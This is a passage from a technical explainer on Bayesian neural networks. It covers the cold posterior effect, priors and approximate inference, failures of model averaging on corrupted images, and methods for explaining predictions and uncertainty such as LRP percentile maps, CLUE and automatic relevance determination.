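Augmentation probably interferes by making the likelihood too weak. The sampler uses one random version of an image at a time, so in the long run all the versions together count as one example. With eight versions, each counts as an eighth of an example. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on one version, while a rival gives it 0.99. Counting that version as a full example would roughly halve the ratio of the network's posterior probability to its rival's, but counting it as an eighth lowers the ratio by only 8%. The posterior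 therefore retains many networks that fit the training images loosely, and cooling removes them.

*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) derived this softening and connected it to a more general problem, which is that a Bayesian classifier can overestimate data uncertainty. In regression, the modeller can set the amount of noise in the data, but a standard classifier has no such setting. If all sets of class probabilities were equally likely beforehand, seeing one label would raise the expected probability of that class to only 2/(C + 1), where C is the number of classes. With 100 classes this is about 2%, even for an image whose label is certainly right. Real networks do not start from such a uniform prior, but the example shows how the overestimate can arise. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the likelihood with one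 whose noise level they could set, and matched the cold posterior's performance at T = 1, even with augmentation.

Counting every version as a full example would instead overstate the evidence, since eight versions of one photograph contain less information than eight photographs. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) modelled the correlation between versions and proved that a tempered posterior approximates the correct one under that model.

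The likelihood may also be wrong because of how people assemble data sets. In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), Aitchison considered collections that keep only images on which several labellers agree. If three labellers choose independently and each picks a class with probability p, they all pick it with probability p³. Each surviving label should then count about three times, much as it does in a cold posterior. Marek and colleagues point out that the near-exact sampler showed no need for cooling on the same curated photographs, which is hard for this theory to explain.

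Data augmentation does not fully explain the cold posterior effect either. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built models that include augmentation in a principled way, and cooling the posterior still helped. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation alone, with augmentation alone and with the prior alone.

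To test whether a different prior could replace cooling, Marek and colleagues designed one that favours confident predictions on the training images. It adds this term to the log prior for each image, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and v is a lower limit such as −10:

Σₖ (α − 1) × max(log pₖ, v)

With α below 1, the term is larger when some classes have very low probabilities. Reducing α raised test accuracy on augmented CIFAR-10 from 89% to almost 94% at T = 1, nearly as high as with a cold posterior. But the prior also favors confident predictions of the wrong class. When the sampler started from random weights with α below 0.8, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Starting from a network that already classified every training image correctly avoided this. Marek and colleagues still recommend cooling in practice because a cold posterior is much easier to sample.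 Their prior also encodes a belief about how clean the labels are, so it corrects much the same fault as Kapoor and colleagues' likelihood.

Approximate inference can misstate uncertainty even when the prior and the likelihood are right. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved that mean-field inference in linear regression with the usual Gaussian prior is, on average, underconfident on inputs like the training data, despite its reputation for overconfidence.

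The earlier example of two weights, whose sum the data determined closely, shows both errors. For an input whose output is the difference between the weights, the mean-field standard deviation is 0.20 and the true one is 1.41. For an input whose output is their sum, the kind the training data covered, the mean-field value is again 0.20, but the true one is 0.14. Cooling to T = 0.5 reduces both mean-field values to 0.14, which is correct for the sum but only a tenth of the true value for the difference.

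A temperature chosen on familiar data can therefore make the model more overconfident on unfamiliar data. Odgers and colleagues found that a warm posterior (T above 1) worked better on inputs unlike the training data.

### Which matters more, the prior or the method

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares the influence of the prior with that of the approximation. It tests four priors at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, without data augmentation, on the image data sets MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. The priors are the Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy distributions, the last three of which make very large weights more likely than the Gaussian does.

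The methods included two kinds of mean-field inference (Bayes by Backprop and IVON), linearised Laplace, and particle methods. A particle method trains several networks together and pushes their weights or predictions apart so that the networks do not all converge on the same solution.

Within each method, the results for the four priors were nearly the same at every temperature. The differences between methods were much larger:

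- Mean-field inference improved considerably with cooling, but was the weakest approach even at its best temperature.
- Linearised Laplace gave mixed results, with good likelihoods and poor calibration error.
- Particle methods depended little on temperature, and often matched or beat ordinary training. Those that push predictions apart were slightly more sensitive to it than those that push weights apart.

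Cheng and colleagues advise engineers to choose the method first, then tune the temperature on held-out data, and only then choose among simple priors.

This is good evidence about those four priors but weak evidence about priors in general. All four treat the weights as independent and centre them on zero. The researchers also kept each prior's settings fixed and chose the training settings by accuracy, which may not favour good uncertainty estimates. Earlier work cited in the paper found that priors with heavier tails did help when a sampling method approximated the posterior, so a crude approximation may hide the differences between priors.

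The experiments suggest that the cold posterior effect has several causes. Without augmentation, mean-field inference needed cooling but near-exact sampling did not, which points to the approximation. With augmentation, sampling methods needed it too, which points to the likelihood. The effect also extends beyond classifiers. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures clearly improved agents that learn to play simple video games. An engineer who finds that T = 0.01 works best can conclude that something is wrong, but can't identify the cause from the temperature alone. Tuning the temperature on held-out data is also a form of recalibration, so the theoretical guarantee for the exact posterior no longer applies.

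### Why exact averaging can fail on corrupted images

The near-exact experiment's most damaging result concerns corrupted images, not augmentation. On these images, where averaging over many explanations should help most, the near-exact average was no more accurate than a single ordinary network, and every approximation in the table that needed less compute did better.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found an explanation. Covariate shift is a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not.

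In MNIST, many pixels near the edge are black, with value zero, in every training image. The first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weights on these pixels never affect a training prediction. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on these weights, and their posterior is identical to their prior.

Suppose that 100 such weights contribute to an output score, each with a prior variance of 1, and that noise in a test image sets each of the 100 pixels to 0.5. In every network drawn from the posterior, the score then gains a random error:

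error = 0.5 × w₁ + … + 0.5 × w₁₀₀

variance = 100 × 0.5² × 1 = 25

The standard deviation is 5. Ordinary training with weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, adds no error. The data have no effect on these weights, so the penalty shrinks them to zero and the noisy pixels contribute nothing.

An error of this size is serious. In a two-class problem, a score of 3 before the noise gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. With the noise, about 27% of the sampled networks predict the wrong class, and the average probability of the correct class falls to roughly 0.71. The averaged prediction is still correct in this simple case, and lower confidence is a reasonable response to an odd image.

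In a deep network, the errors cancel less completely. A typical hidden unit outputs its weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum should be zero, the unit outputs zero in an ordinary network. With a random error of standard deviation 5, its average output is 2.0, because the unit passes on positive errors but replaces negative ones with zero. Later layers receive a signal that is wrong on average, and drawing more samples from the posterior does not remove this average error.

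The fault here is in the prior, not in Bayes' rule. The prior gives the weights at the edge of the image the same spread as those in the centre, although most people would expect the edge to be irrelevant.

Black pixels are one case of a broader problem, which arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs stays constant throughout the training data, because the matching combination of weights then keeps its prior spread. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over an image, constant patterns within small patches cause the same problem. Random noise tends to break such patterns, while rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves them. This matches the results, in which Bayesian networks did worst on noise and best on rotations and shifts.

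Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly on MNIST. When they added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, the Bayesian network performed much worse, while an ordinary one was hardly affected. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

Bayesian averaging can greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted images. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a near-exact Bayesian average of ResNet-20 was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary network, although the Bayesian network was more than five points better on normal images. On foggy or brightened digits, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 improved accuracy with some kinds of noise but reduced it with other corruptions.

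Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is trained in the ordinary way, which shrinks the unused weights. Monte Carlo dropout benefits similarly. Linearised Laplace should also be safer, since its average score is that of the trained network. These methods may therefore do well on corrupted images because they approximate the posterior badly. More accurate inference would not help unless the prior also improved.

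### Priors that use the data or describe functions

One remedy is to make the prior narrow in directions that the training inputs do not cover. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed this prior for the first layer's weights:

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive number. The prior is still legitimate because it uses the inputs and not the labels. A pixel that is always black has no variance, so its weight gets a prior variance of only ε. If ε is 0.0001, the random error in the example falls from 5 to 0.05.

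This prior made Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles on many corruptions, but on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian network remained worse than an ordinary one. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the gain was small until the researchers added a further constraint on the weights. The prior covers only the first layer, so a hidden unit that always outputs zero in training still causes the same problem in later layers. The experiments used small networks because near-exact sampling takes so much computation.

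A more basic difficulty is that the prior treats whatever did not vary in training as irrelevant. This is sensible for noise at the edge of a digit image. But if no lesion in a hospital's training scans reaches the edge, the same prior would lead the network to ignore a new lesion that does, and its uncertainty would not rise.

Function-space priors take a different approach and describe the outputs directly. They usually rely on a Gaussian process, which specifies how strongly the outputs at any two inputs should be correlated. A common choice is

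correlation(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

With ℓ = 1, the correlation between outputs is 0.88 for inputs 0.5 apart and 0.01 for inputs 3 apart. An engineer who expects a smooth curve, or one that repeats every day, can express that belief this way, but doing so with a prior over weights is practically impossible. *laplax* (2025), a software library for Laplace approximations, offers such priors and recommends them for scientific problems, where researchers often know a lot about the function beforehand. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) cites several studies in which such priors made automated searches for good designs more robust.

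The network still has weights, which must be connected to the chosen functions. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) adjusts both the activation functions and the prior over weights of a wide, shallow network until it behaves like the desired Gaussian process. More often, training compares the network's outputs with the prior at a finite set of inputs, which *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) calls a measurement set.

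The choice of these inputs limits what the prior can do. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies a smoothness prior to predicted ship movements and recommends inputs that cover the conditions ships normally meet, with extra inputs near turns and slowdowns. Away from the chosen inputs, the network's behaviour still depends on its architecture and weights. In the MNIST example, a function-space prior would help with noisy edges only if the chosen inputs included images with them, so the engineer would have to anticipate the shift.

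It is also hard to say which images should have similar outputs. Moving a photograph a few pixels to the left can change almost every pixel value without changing what it shows. A smoothness prior based on pixel differences would treat the two versions as nearly unrelated.

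## Explaining a prediction and explaining why the model is unsure

Even with a well-chosen prior, a Bayesian network gives a radiologist only numbers, such as a 0.765 probability that a lesion is benign. Advocates also claim that Bayesian methods make networks more interpretable, but people use that word for at least three things:

- the reasons for one prediction, such as the parts of a scan that made the network favour "benign"
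- the reasons for one uncertainty estimate, such as the parts that made the sampled networks disagree
- an account of the network's inner workings, meaning what its layers and units compute

A model's prediction, its uncertainty and its inner workings may each need a different explanation. For example, a smooth border may be why most of the sampled networks call a lesion benign, while a dark spot is why one of them disagrees. Neither fact explains how a network detects a border, which requires separate tools. Predictions and uncertainty estimates are easier to connect to a distribution over weights than inner workings are, because an engineer can analyse the same scan with every sampled network and compare the results.

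### From one heatmap to many

Attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes them by starting from the output score and working backwards through the network:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the signal from unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to unit j in the next layer, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. Each unit passes its relevance back to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. Suppose a unit with relevance 2 received 3 from a lesion's smooth border and 1 from a scanner mark. The border then gets relevance 1.5 and the mark gets 0.5. If the mark had contributed −1, the relevances would be 3 and −1. The total relevance is the same in every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output score.

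The heatmap depends on the weights, so a distribution over weights implies a distribution over heatmaps. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) proposed drawing many weight settings from an approximate posterior, computing an LRP map for each, and summarising the maps pixel by pixel with percentiles. A pixel's 5th percentile is positive only if at least about 95% of the sampled networks give that pixel positive relevance, whereas a positive 95th percentile requires only about 5% of them to do so. A follow-up paper, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021), called the 5th-percentile summary the intersection and the 95th-percentile summary the union.

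The summaries can differ greatly. For example, 100 sampled networks might all give a scan an output score of 2. Half of them might assign a relevance of 2 to the border and 0 to the scanner mark, while the other half do the reverse.

| Summary | Border | Scanner mark |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| 5th percentile (intersection) | 0 | 0 |
| 95th percentile (union) | 2 | 2 |

The average map suggests a network that uses both features equally, but no network in the sample does. The intersection is blank even though every network bases its score on specific features. None of the three summaries shows that the networks fall into two groups.

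Bykov and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to group similar explanation maps. They took a small network trained with dropout, sampled its explanations for one picture of trousers, and found seven clusters. They interpret each cluster as a prediction strategy and its share of the samples as the strategy's strength. But the seven clusters are weak evidence for seven distinct strategies, because the samples all came from one trained network with some units switched off, and a clustering algorithm can divide even a smooth spread of maps into groups.

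The average map does have one clear meaning. Bykov and colleagues proved that, for some attribution methods,

average of the sampled networks' maps = map of the averaged output

This holds if the method is linear in the network's output, as the gradient is. It also holds for the basic LRP rule above in networks whose units output either their input or zero. An engineer can then explain the averaged predictor one network at a time, without holding them all in memory. However, LRP usually starts from the raw score, while a Bayesian model average averages probabilities, so the two averages are not quite the same function. If a hospital deploys the average, the average map is still a reasonable description of what the system responds to, though it doesn't describe how any single network in it reaches its prediction.

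### Tests on benchmark and pathology images

In one example from the 2020 paper, a standard image classifier correctly labelled a photograph "castle". The ordinary LRP map gave positive relevance to both the castle and a lamppost, while the 5th-percentile map marked only the castle.

Bykov and colleagues tested the maps on 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 photographs. They replaced pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant, and tracked the network's score for the right class. The faster the score falls, the better the map has identified the pixels the network uses. The 5th-percentile map did better than ordinary LRP. The median map was almost the same as the ordinary one.

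This is useful evidence because the test depends on the network's behaviour, not on what looks sensible to a person. Whether the benefit comes from Bayesian inference is less clear. The samples came from Monte Carlo dropout, and according to the later paper, adding random noise to a network's weights gives explanations somewhat like those from a Laplace approximation. The benefit may come mostly from filtering out noise in a single heatmap, which would not require an accurate posterior.

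In their 2021 paper, Bykov and colleagues tested whether the maps highlighted the right object. They pasted handwritten digits onto unrelated photographs, so that only the digit was informative, and drew 100 maps for each of 10,000 test images. The first number in each cell is the chance that a random digit pixel has higher relevance than a random background pixel. The second is the share of positive relevance that falls on the digit. A random map scores 0.50 and 0.25.

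| Map | Deep ensemble | Laplace | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with the average weights | – | 0.54 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.92 |
| Average | 0.50 / 0.94 | 0.50 / 0.85 | 0.51 / 0.91 |
| 5th percentile | 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.99 |
| 95th percentile | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.87 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union covers more of the object and that the intersection is more trustworthy where it is positive. Averaging, the summary with the best theoretical support, barely improved on a single network.

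The first number for the 5th percentile is far below chance, by about as much as the number for the 95th is above it. This would happen if relevance on the digit varied widely in both directions while relevance on the background stayed near zero. The union would then do well mainly because it finds pixels with large scores of either sign. The absolute values of a single network's map might do the same, so they would be a fairer baseline.

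The researchers also used 22,302 image patches from 200 lung cancer cases at the Charité hospital in Berlin. They trained a classifier with 87% test accuracy and compared its heatmaps with cancer cells that pathologists had marked. The chance that a marked pixel ranked above an unmarked one was 0.65 for a single network, 0.66 for the average map and 0.72 for the 95th percentile. The standard deviation between images was about 0.17, so the benefit for any one slide is uncertain. Bykov and colleagues suggest high percentiles for screening, where the main danger is missing a small tumour, and low percentiles for showing pathologists the most certain regions.

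Both tests give higher scores to maps that highlight what a person considers relevant. If a network relied on the background, an accurate map would score badly.

### Equally good models with different reasons

The two groups in the toy example, one relying on the border and the other on the scanner mark, have real counterparts. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved that two classifiers can give the same label to every input and have completely different gradients almost everywhere. They start with a classifier that answers "yes" when its score is positive, and any smooth, bounded function g. In each region where the classifier gives one answer, they shift g up or down by a constant until its sign matches. The shifted function gives the same answers as the classifier but, except close to the boundaries between regions, has the slopes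 of g. An attribution method based on gradients would therefore explain identical decisions differently.

The theorem shows only that this is possible. To see whether it happens, Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on each of seven data sets, changing only the random start or removing one training example. On a German credit-risk data set, two networks with different starts shared an average of only 1.35 of their five most important features for the same applicant, compared with 1.0 for two different applicants assessed by the same network. Networks with the same start shared about 2.5 when a single training example was removed. This data set has only 800 training examples, and agreement was higher on several larger ones. On a census data set used to predict income, networks with different starts shared more than four of their top five features.

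Some of these networks also made different decisions, which would naturally change the explanations. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) removed this complication by comparing attributions only when two networks predicted the same class. Its experiments applied four attribution methods to pools of 100 networks, varying either the random start, the order of the training data, or the units that dropout switched off. The attributions still differed between networks that made the same prediction. On tabular data, changing the random start generally caused the largest differences in which features ranked as most important, while on images the effects of the three sources were more similar.

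A Laplace approximation or Monte Carlo dropout samples models around one trained network, so it may miss much of the variety in explanations that comes from training from different starting points. A deep ensemble is more likely to show that variety.

A posterior over one architecture's weights cannot show how a different kind of model would explain the same decision. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models with matching predictions on 24 data sets. The study used SHAP, which credits each feature with its average effect when added to different subsets of the other features. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the correlation between the two models' feature rankings was below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different kinds of model, especially decision trees and linear models.

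A linear model's SHAP score for a feature is

weight × (the feature's value − its average value)

If income depends on education multiplied by experience, a tree can give education more credit when experience is high, while a linear model gives it the same credit regardless of experience. Thackshanaramana argues that more data will not remove this difference. The theorem is less informative about neural networks, and Thackshanaramana concedes that it does not cover some of the variation among networks of the same kind. Two models can also give the same labels with different underlying scores, so part of the disagreement may reflect real differences in what the models computed.

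#### What averaging does

Black and colleagues' remedy is a selective ensemble, in which several networks vote and the ensemble answers only if a statistical test shows that the majority is unlikely to be due to chance. At the usual 5% threshold, an ensemble of five networks can never answer, because even a unanimous vote would occur 6.25% of the time if each network chose between two answers at random. An ensemble of ten can answer if at least nine agree. In the tests, selective ensembles of ten never contradicted one another. They gave no answer in 3–6% of cases on six of the data sets and 29% on the credit data.

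Averaging the members' attributions also made explanations more repeatable, roughly doubling agreement on the main measures. Averaging anything noisy should have this effect, and it is valuable to a bank that has to give an applicant the same reasons after retraining its model. But repeatable reasons can still be a mixture of different networks' reasons. If half the networks rely on income and half on age, the average for every large ensemble will include some of each. The averaged gradients also don't exactly explain the ensemble's decision, which is a vote on labels. A small change in an input usually changes no votes, so the vote's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

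### CLUE: changing the input until the network is confident

When a network is uncertain, an explanation of its prediction may depend heavily on chance details of its training. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes explaining the uncertainty instead. CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations) looks for the smallest plausible change to an input that would make the network confident.

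The obvious method is to adjust the pixels directly in whatever direction lowers the uncertainty. This tends to add speckles that make the network confident without changing anything a person would recognise. CLUE avoids this with a variational autoencoder, a generative model with two parts. An encoder compresses an input into a short code z, and a decoder turns a code back into an input. The decoder has learned from real examples, so its outputs tend to look like them. The search runs as follows:

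1. Encode the uncertain input x₀ to get a starting code z.
2. Decode z into an input x(z), and compute the Bayesian network's uncertainty about it.
3. Calculate the loss L(z) = H(y | x(z)) + λ × |x(z) − x₀|.
4. Adjust z to lower the loss, and repeat from step 2 for up to 35 rounds.
5. Decode the final code and highlight how the result differs from x₀.

H is the entropy of the prediction, and the second term is the sum of the absolute changes to the input. A larger λ keeps the result closer to the original input. For a handwritten digit that could be read as two different numbers, CLUE might redraw the ambiguous stroke and highlight it as the explanation.

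One input can have several such explanations. If a model gives a lesion a 0.5 probability of being benign, it would become confident if the border were smoother or if it were more ragged. Starting the search from slightly different codes can reveal both explanations. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) introduced versions of the method designed to find different explanations, and a faster version that learns a single change for a whole group of uncertain inputs.

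#### Testing CLUE against a known source of data

Nobody knows the true uncertainty of a real photograph, so Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on artificial data whose uncertainty they did know. They trained a separate generative model on real data, treated it as the truth, and used it to generate the artificial data. They then trained a Bayesian network on these data and used CLUE to explain the network's uncertain predictions. Finally, they checked whether CLUE's changes reduced the true noise or the network's actual errors, rather than only the uncertainty the network reported.

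CLUE was compared with a single step along the gradient of the uncertainty, and with U-FIDO, which replaces selected features with values predicted from the rest. Each method was scored from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) on a combination of how much uncertainty it explained and how far it changed the input. On handwritten digits, CLUE scored 0.26 for model uncertainty and 0.27 for data uncertainty, U-FIDO scored 0.38 and 0.50, and the gradient step scored 0.66 and 0.68. Across all five data sets and both kinds of uncertainty, CLUE and U-FIDO each came first in four of the ten comparisons, and U-FIDO tended to do better on data with few features. On data about criminal reoffending, all three methods scored 0.71 for model uncertainty, the same as a method that changes nothing.

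CLUE's explanations also depend on the quality of its generative model. In tests on digits, passing an uncertain image through a weak autoencoder was enough to make the network more confident, because the autoencoder failed to reproduce the image's odd details. CLUE then highlighted those details whether or not they had caused the uncertainty. A generative model with more capacity reduced the problem. In a hospital, the same thing could happen with a real feature of a lesion that is rare in the model's training data.

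#### The user study

Antorán and colleagues also tested whether CLUE helps people predict when a network will be unsure. They showed participants one person's record on which the network was uncertain and a similar record on which it was confident, then asked whether the network would be confident about a third. The questions used data on law school admissions and criminal reoffending. Four groups of ten graduate students in machine learning each answered 18 questions, and the groups differed only in how the researchers chose the confident example.

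| Source of the confident example | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Another person's choice of a similar real record | 62.2% |
| Random choice | 61.7% |
| Gradient step | 52.8% |

This is a large difference, and the task measures understanding better than asking people whether they like an explanation. But the groups were small and answers from the same student are not independent, so the very low p-values in the paper overstate the certainty. The participants also knew much more about machine learning than most doctors or loan officers. The study tested whether they could predict the network's uncertainty, and a person could learn to do that perfectly without knowing when the network is wrong.

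### Scoring the uncertainty one feature at a time

Another way to explain uncertainty is to hide one part of the input and see what happens. Chai (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, defined the contribution of part i as

ΔUᵢ = U(all parts known) − U(part i unknown)

To treat a part as unknown, the method repeatedly fills it with plausible values based on the surrounding pixels and averages the predictions. A positive ΔUᵢ means that including the part makes the network less certain. U can be the total, model or data uncertainty.

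Suppose that hiding a dark spot on a lesion changes the "benign" probabilities from the toy networks A, B and C from 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80. With their original posterior probabilities, the entropy split gives:

| | Spot visible | Spot hidden | ΔU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty (bits) | 0.41 | 0.01 | +0.40 |
| Data uncertainty (bits) | 0.38 | 0.52 | −0.14 |

The spot makes the individual networks more certain on average, but it also makes them disagree. From the calculation, a radiologist would learn where to look but not whether C is right about the spot.

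Chai found a similar pattern in small photographs that were difficult for a Bayesian network. The main object usually reduced data uncertainty, while unusual surroundings increased model uncertainty. For example, grey water around a ship increased model uncertainty, perhaps because most ships in the training set were on blue water. When the network misclassified a horse as a deer, a fence in the picture increased model uncertainty.

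These readings are plausible guesses about the training data, and Chai tested the idea directly in one case. Chai first trained the network with only 10% of the training images of ships, then gradually added the rest. In the single test image used, which showed a ship, the areas that had increased model uncertainty faded, as they should if a lack of examples had caused them. Data uncertainty also fell, although adding examples should not affect it, so the maps for the two kinds of uncertainty were only partly separate.

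CLUE changes several features together to produce an example the model is confident about, which is easy to show to a person. Chai's method hides features and scores each region separately. This can show which regions reduce uncertainty, but it may miss features that matter only in combination.

Uncertainty can be explained without a posterior. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) scores each feature by how badly a model reconstructs it, and can reduce the scores of features that matter little to the prediction. This is a sensible way to find unusual values in a patient's record, but an unusual value is not always a source of doubt, because some extreme measurements make a diagnosis easier.

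#### When a spread of heatmaps explains a spread of predictions

Disagreement among heatmaps looks like another natural measure of where uncertainty comes from. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, worked out how the two are related for ensembles. If the relevances in each network's map add up to its output, then

variance of the output = Σᵢ variance(Rᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ covariance(Rᵢ, Rⱼ)

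The covariances are essential. In the toy example with the border and the scanner mark, each feature has a relevance of 2 in half the networks and 0 in the other half, so each variance is 1. When one relevance is 2 the other is 0, so the two covariance terms are −1 each. The total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is correct because every network gives the same score. A map that showed only the variances would mark both features as sources of uncertainty in the prediction, even though the prediction has none and the networks differ only in which feature they use.

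The formula also fails if the attribution method adds randomness of its own. Some versions of SHAP estimate their scores by random sampling, and LIME fits a simple model to randomly altered inputs. When such a method is run on several networks, its scores differ partly because the networks disagree and partly because of the method's own randomness.

### Whether agreement means that the explanation is right

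Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, tested uncertainty maps made from the variances alone, using two dropout-style approximations. On wine-quality data, they changed one feature at a time to a value four standard deviations above its average and checked whether it rose in the ranking of sources of uncertainty. The altered feature rose with LRP and gradient-based methods but fell with LIME and sampled SHAP, which both also gave almost unrelated rankings when repeated on the same input.

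On handwritten digits, Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of 25 random patches in each image. Each method gave nearly identical rankings on every repetition, but the altered pixels fell in the ranking on average with all of them, so the maps were highly repeatable but apparently wrong. The measure exaggerates the failure somewhat because it divides the change in rank by the original rank. In an image of 784 pixels, a rise can never count for more than 1, while a fall can count for as much as −783, so a few pixels that dropped from near the top could outweigh many that rose. A second measure of the same property gave much better results for several methods, and the two measures were almost uncorrelated.

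There is better evidence that model uncertainty can identify predictions whose explanations deserve less trust. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added meaningless features to data sets, retrained the models and computed SHAP scores. Most of the credit went to the original features when model uncertainty was low, but much more of it went to the meaningless ones when uncertainty was high. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) recommends withholding feature attributions when model uncertainty is high and telling the user that the model lacks training. This is less misleading than showing a heatmap that looks reliable, although the user would still need something like CLUE to learn which feature is causing the uncertainty.

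An explanation can be unfaithful even when its uncertainty is low, because the attribution method itself can make the maps agree across posterior samples. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a 2018 experiment that tested heatmap methods on networks with randomised weights and on networks trained with random labels. Only two of the methods fully passed. For a handwritten zero, many methods produced sensible maps even though the network had been trained on random labels and its predictions were no better than chance. If a method mostly traces the outlines in an image, its maps will agree for every sample from the posterior, whatever the networks have learned.

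*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) proposes a test for methods that express uncertainty as a spread of heatmaps. The spread should grow when an engineer randomises the network's weights or trains it on random labels. If it does not, the method is measuring something other than what the network has learned. Passing the test does not show that the heatmaps are right, since their spread could grow for many reasons.

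Sampled networks can also agree because they rely on the same irrelevant feature. In a well-known collection of photographs, many pictures of horses have a watermark in the corner, and earlier work had shown that a classifier learned to rely on it. When Bykov and colleagues computed 5th-percentile maps for this task, the watermark was still highly relevant, so at least 95% of the sampled networks used it. The map explained the prediction correctly and with little uncertainty, but a person had to recognise that a watermark has nothing to do with horses.

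## What the distribution over weights shows about a network's inner structure

A heatmap can show that a network relies on a watermark, but not which parts of the network detect it. The posterior over a deep Bayesian neural network's weights can help identify those parts only if the engineer builds the model so that particular weights, or groups of weights, have a meaning. In a regression with five coefficients, each coefficient already has a meaning, so the posterior can be interpreted directly.

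### Priors that switch parts off

Automatic relevance determination, which MacKay and Neal developed in the 1990s, gives each input its own prior variance. All the weights leaving input i share it:

wᵢⱼ ~ N(0, vᵢ)

The method learns each vᵢ from the data, usually by maximising p(D). If an input doesn't help the predictions, its variance shrinks towards zero and the input stops affecting the network's output.

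The simplest case has one weight per input and uncorrelated inputs. If the data alone would put a weight at ŵ, with standard error s, then

v = max(0, ŵ² − s²)

posterior mean = ŵ × v / (v + s²)

With s = 0.1, an estimate of 0.50 gives v = 0.24 and a posterior mean of 0.48, so the weight hardly changes. An estimate of 0.08 gives v = 0, which switches the input off. An irrelevant input gets an estimate larger than its standard error about a third of the time, so the method keeps some irrelevant inputs, usually with much smaller weights.

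The method can also remove relevant inputs. If a lesion's diameter and area carry the same information, the method may keep the diameter and remove the area. This would not mean that area is unrelated to cancer.

Sparsity priors apply the same idea to single connections. A spike-and-slab prior makes each weight exactly zero with some probability and otherwise draws it from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The posterior then gives the probability that the connection is active. This probability is easy to interpret but depends on σ. Suppose the prior probability of being active is 50% and the weight is estimated at 0.2, two standard errors from zero. The posterior probability is 66% if σ = 0.3 and 42% if σ = 1, because the wider prior puts more probability on active weights larger in magnitude than 0.2.

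The random switches in Zhang and colleagues' adapters are a similar idea. A switch that is nearly always on suggests that the model depends on that component, but doesn't show what the component does.

Additive models are easier to interpret because each part has a single input:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each f is a small network, and the posterior over its weights gives a distribution over curves, which an engineer can plot as an average with an error band. Suppose the score is the log-odds that a lesion is malignant, and the curve for age is 0.8 at age 70, with a band from 0.2 to 1.4. Being 70 then multiplies the odds by about 2.2, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 4.1, whatever the patient's other features are. The engineer has to fix the average of each curve at zero, because otherwise raising one curve by 1 and lowering another by 1 would change both plots without changing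 any prediction.

However, an additive model cannot represent a ragged border having an effect only in older patients. Adding a term for every pair of inputs fixes this, but with 20 inputs there are 190 pairs to inspect. The approach also suits patient records better than scans, since a curve for a single pixel would mean very little.

### Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

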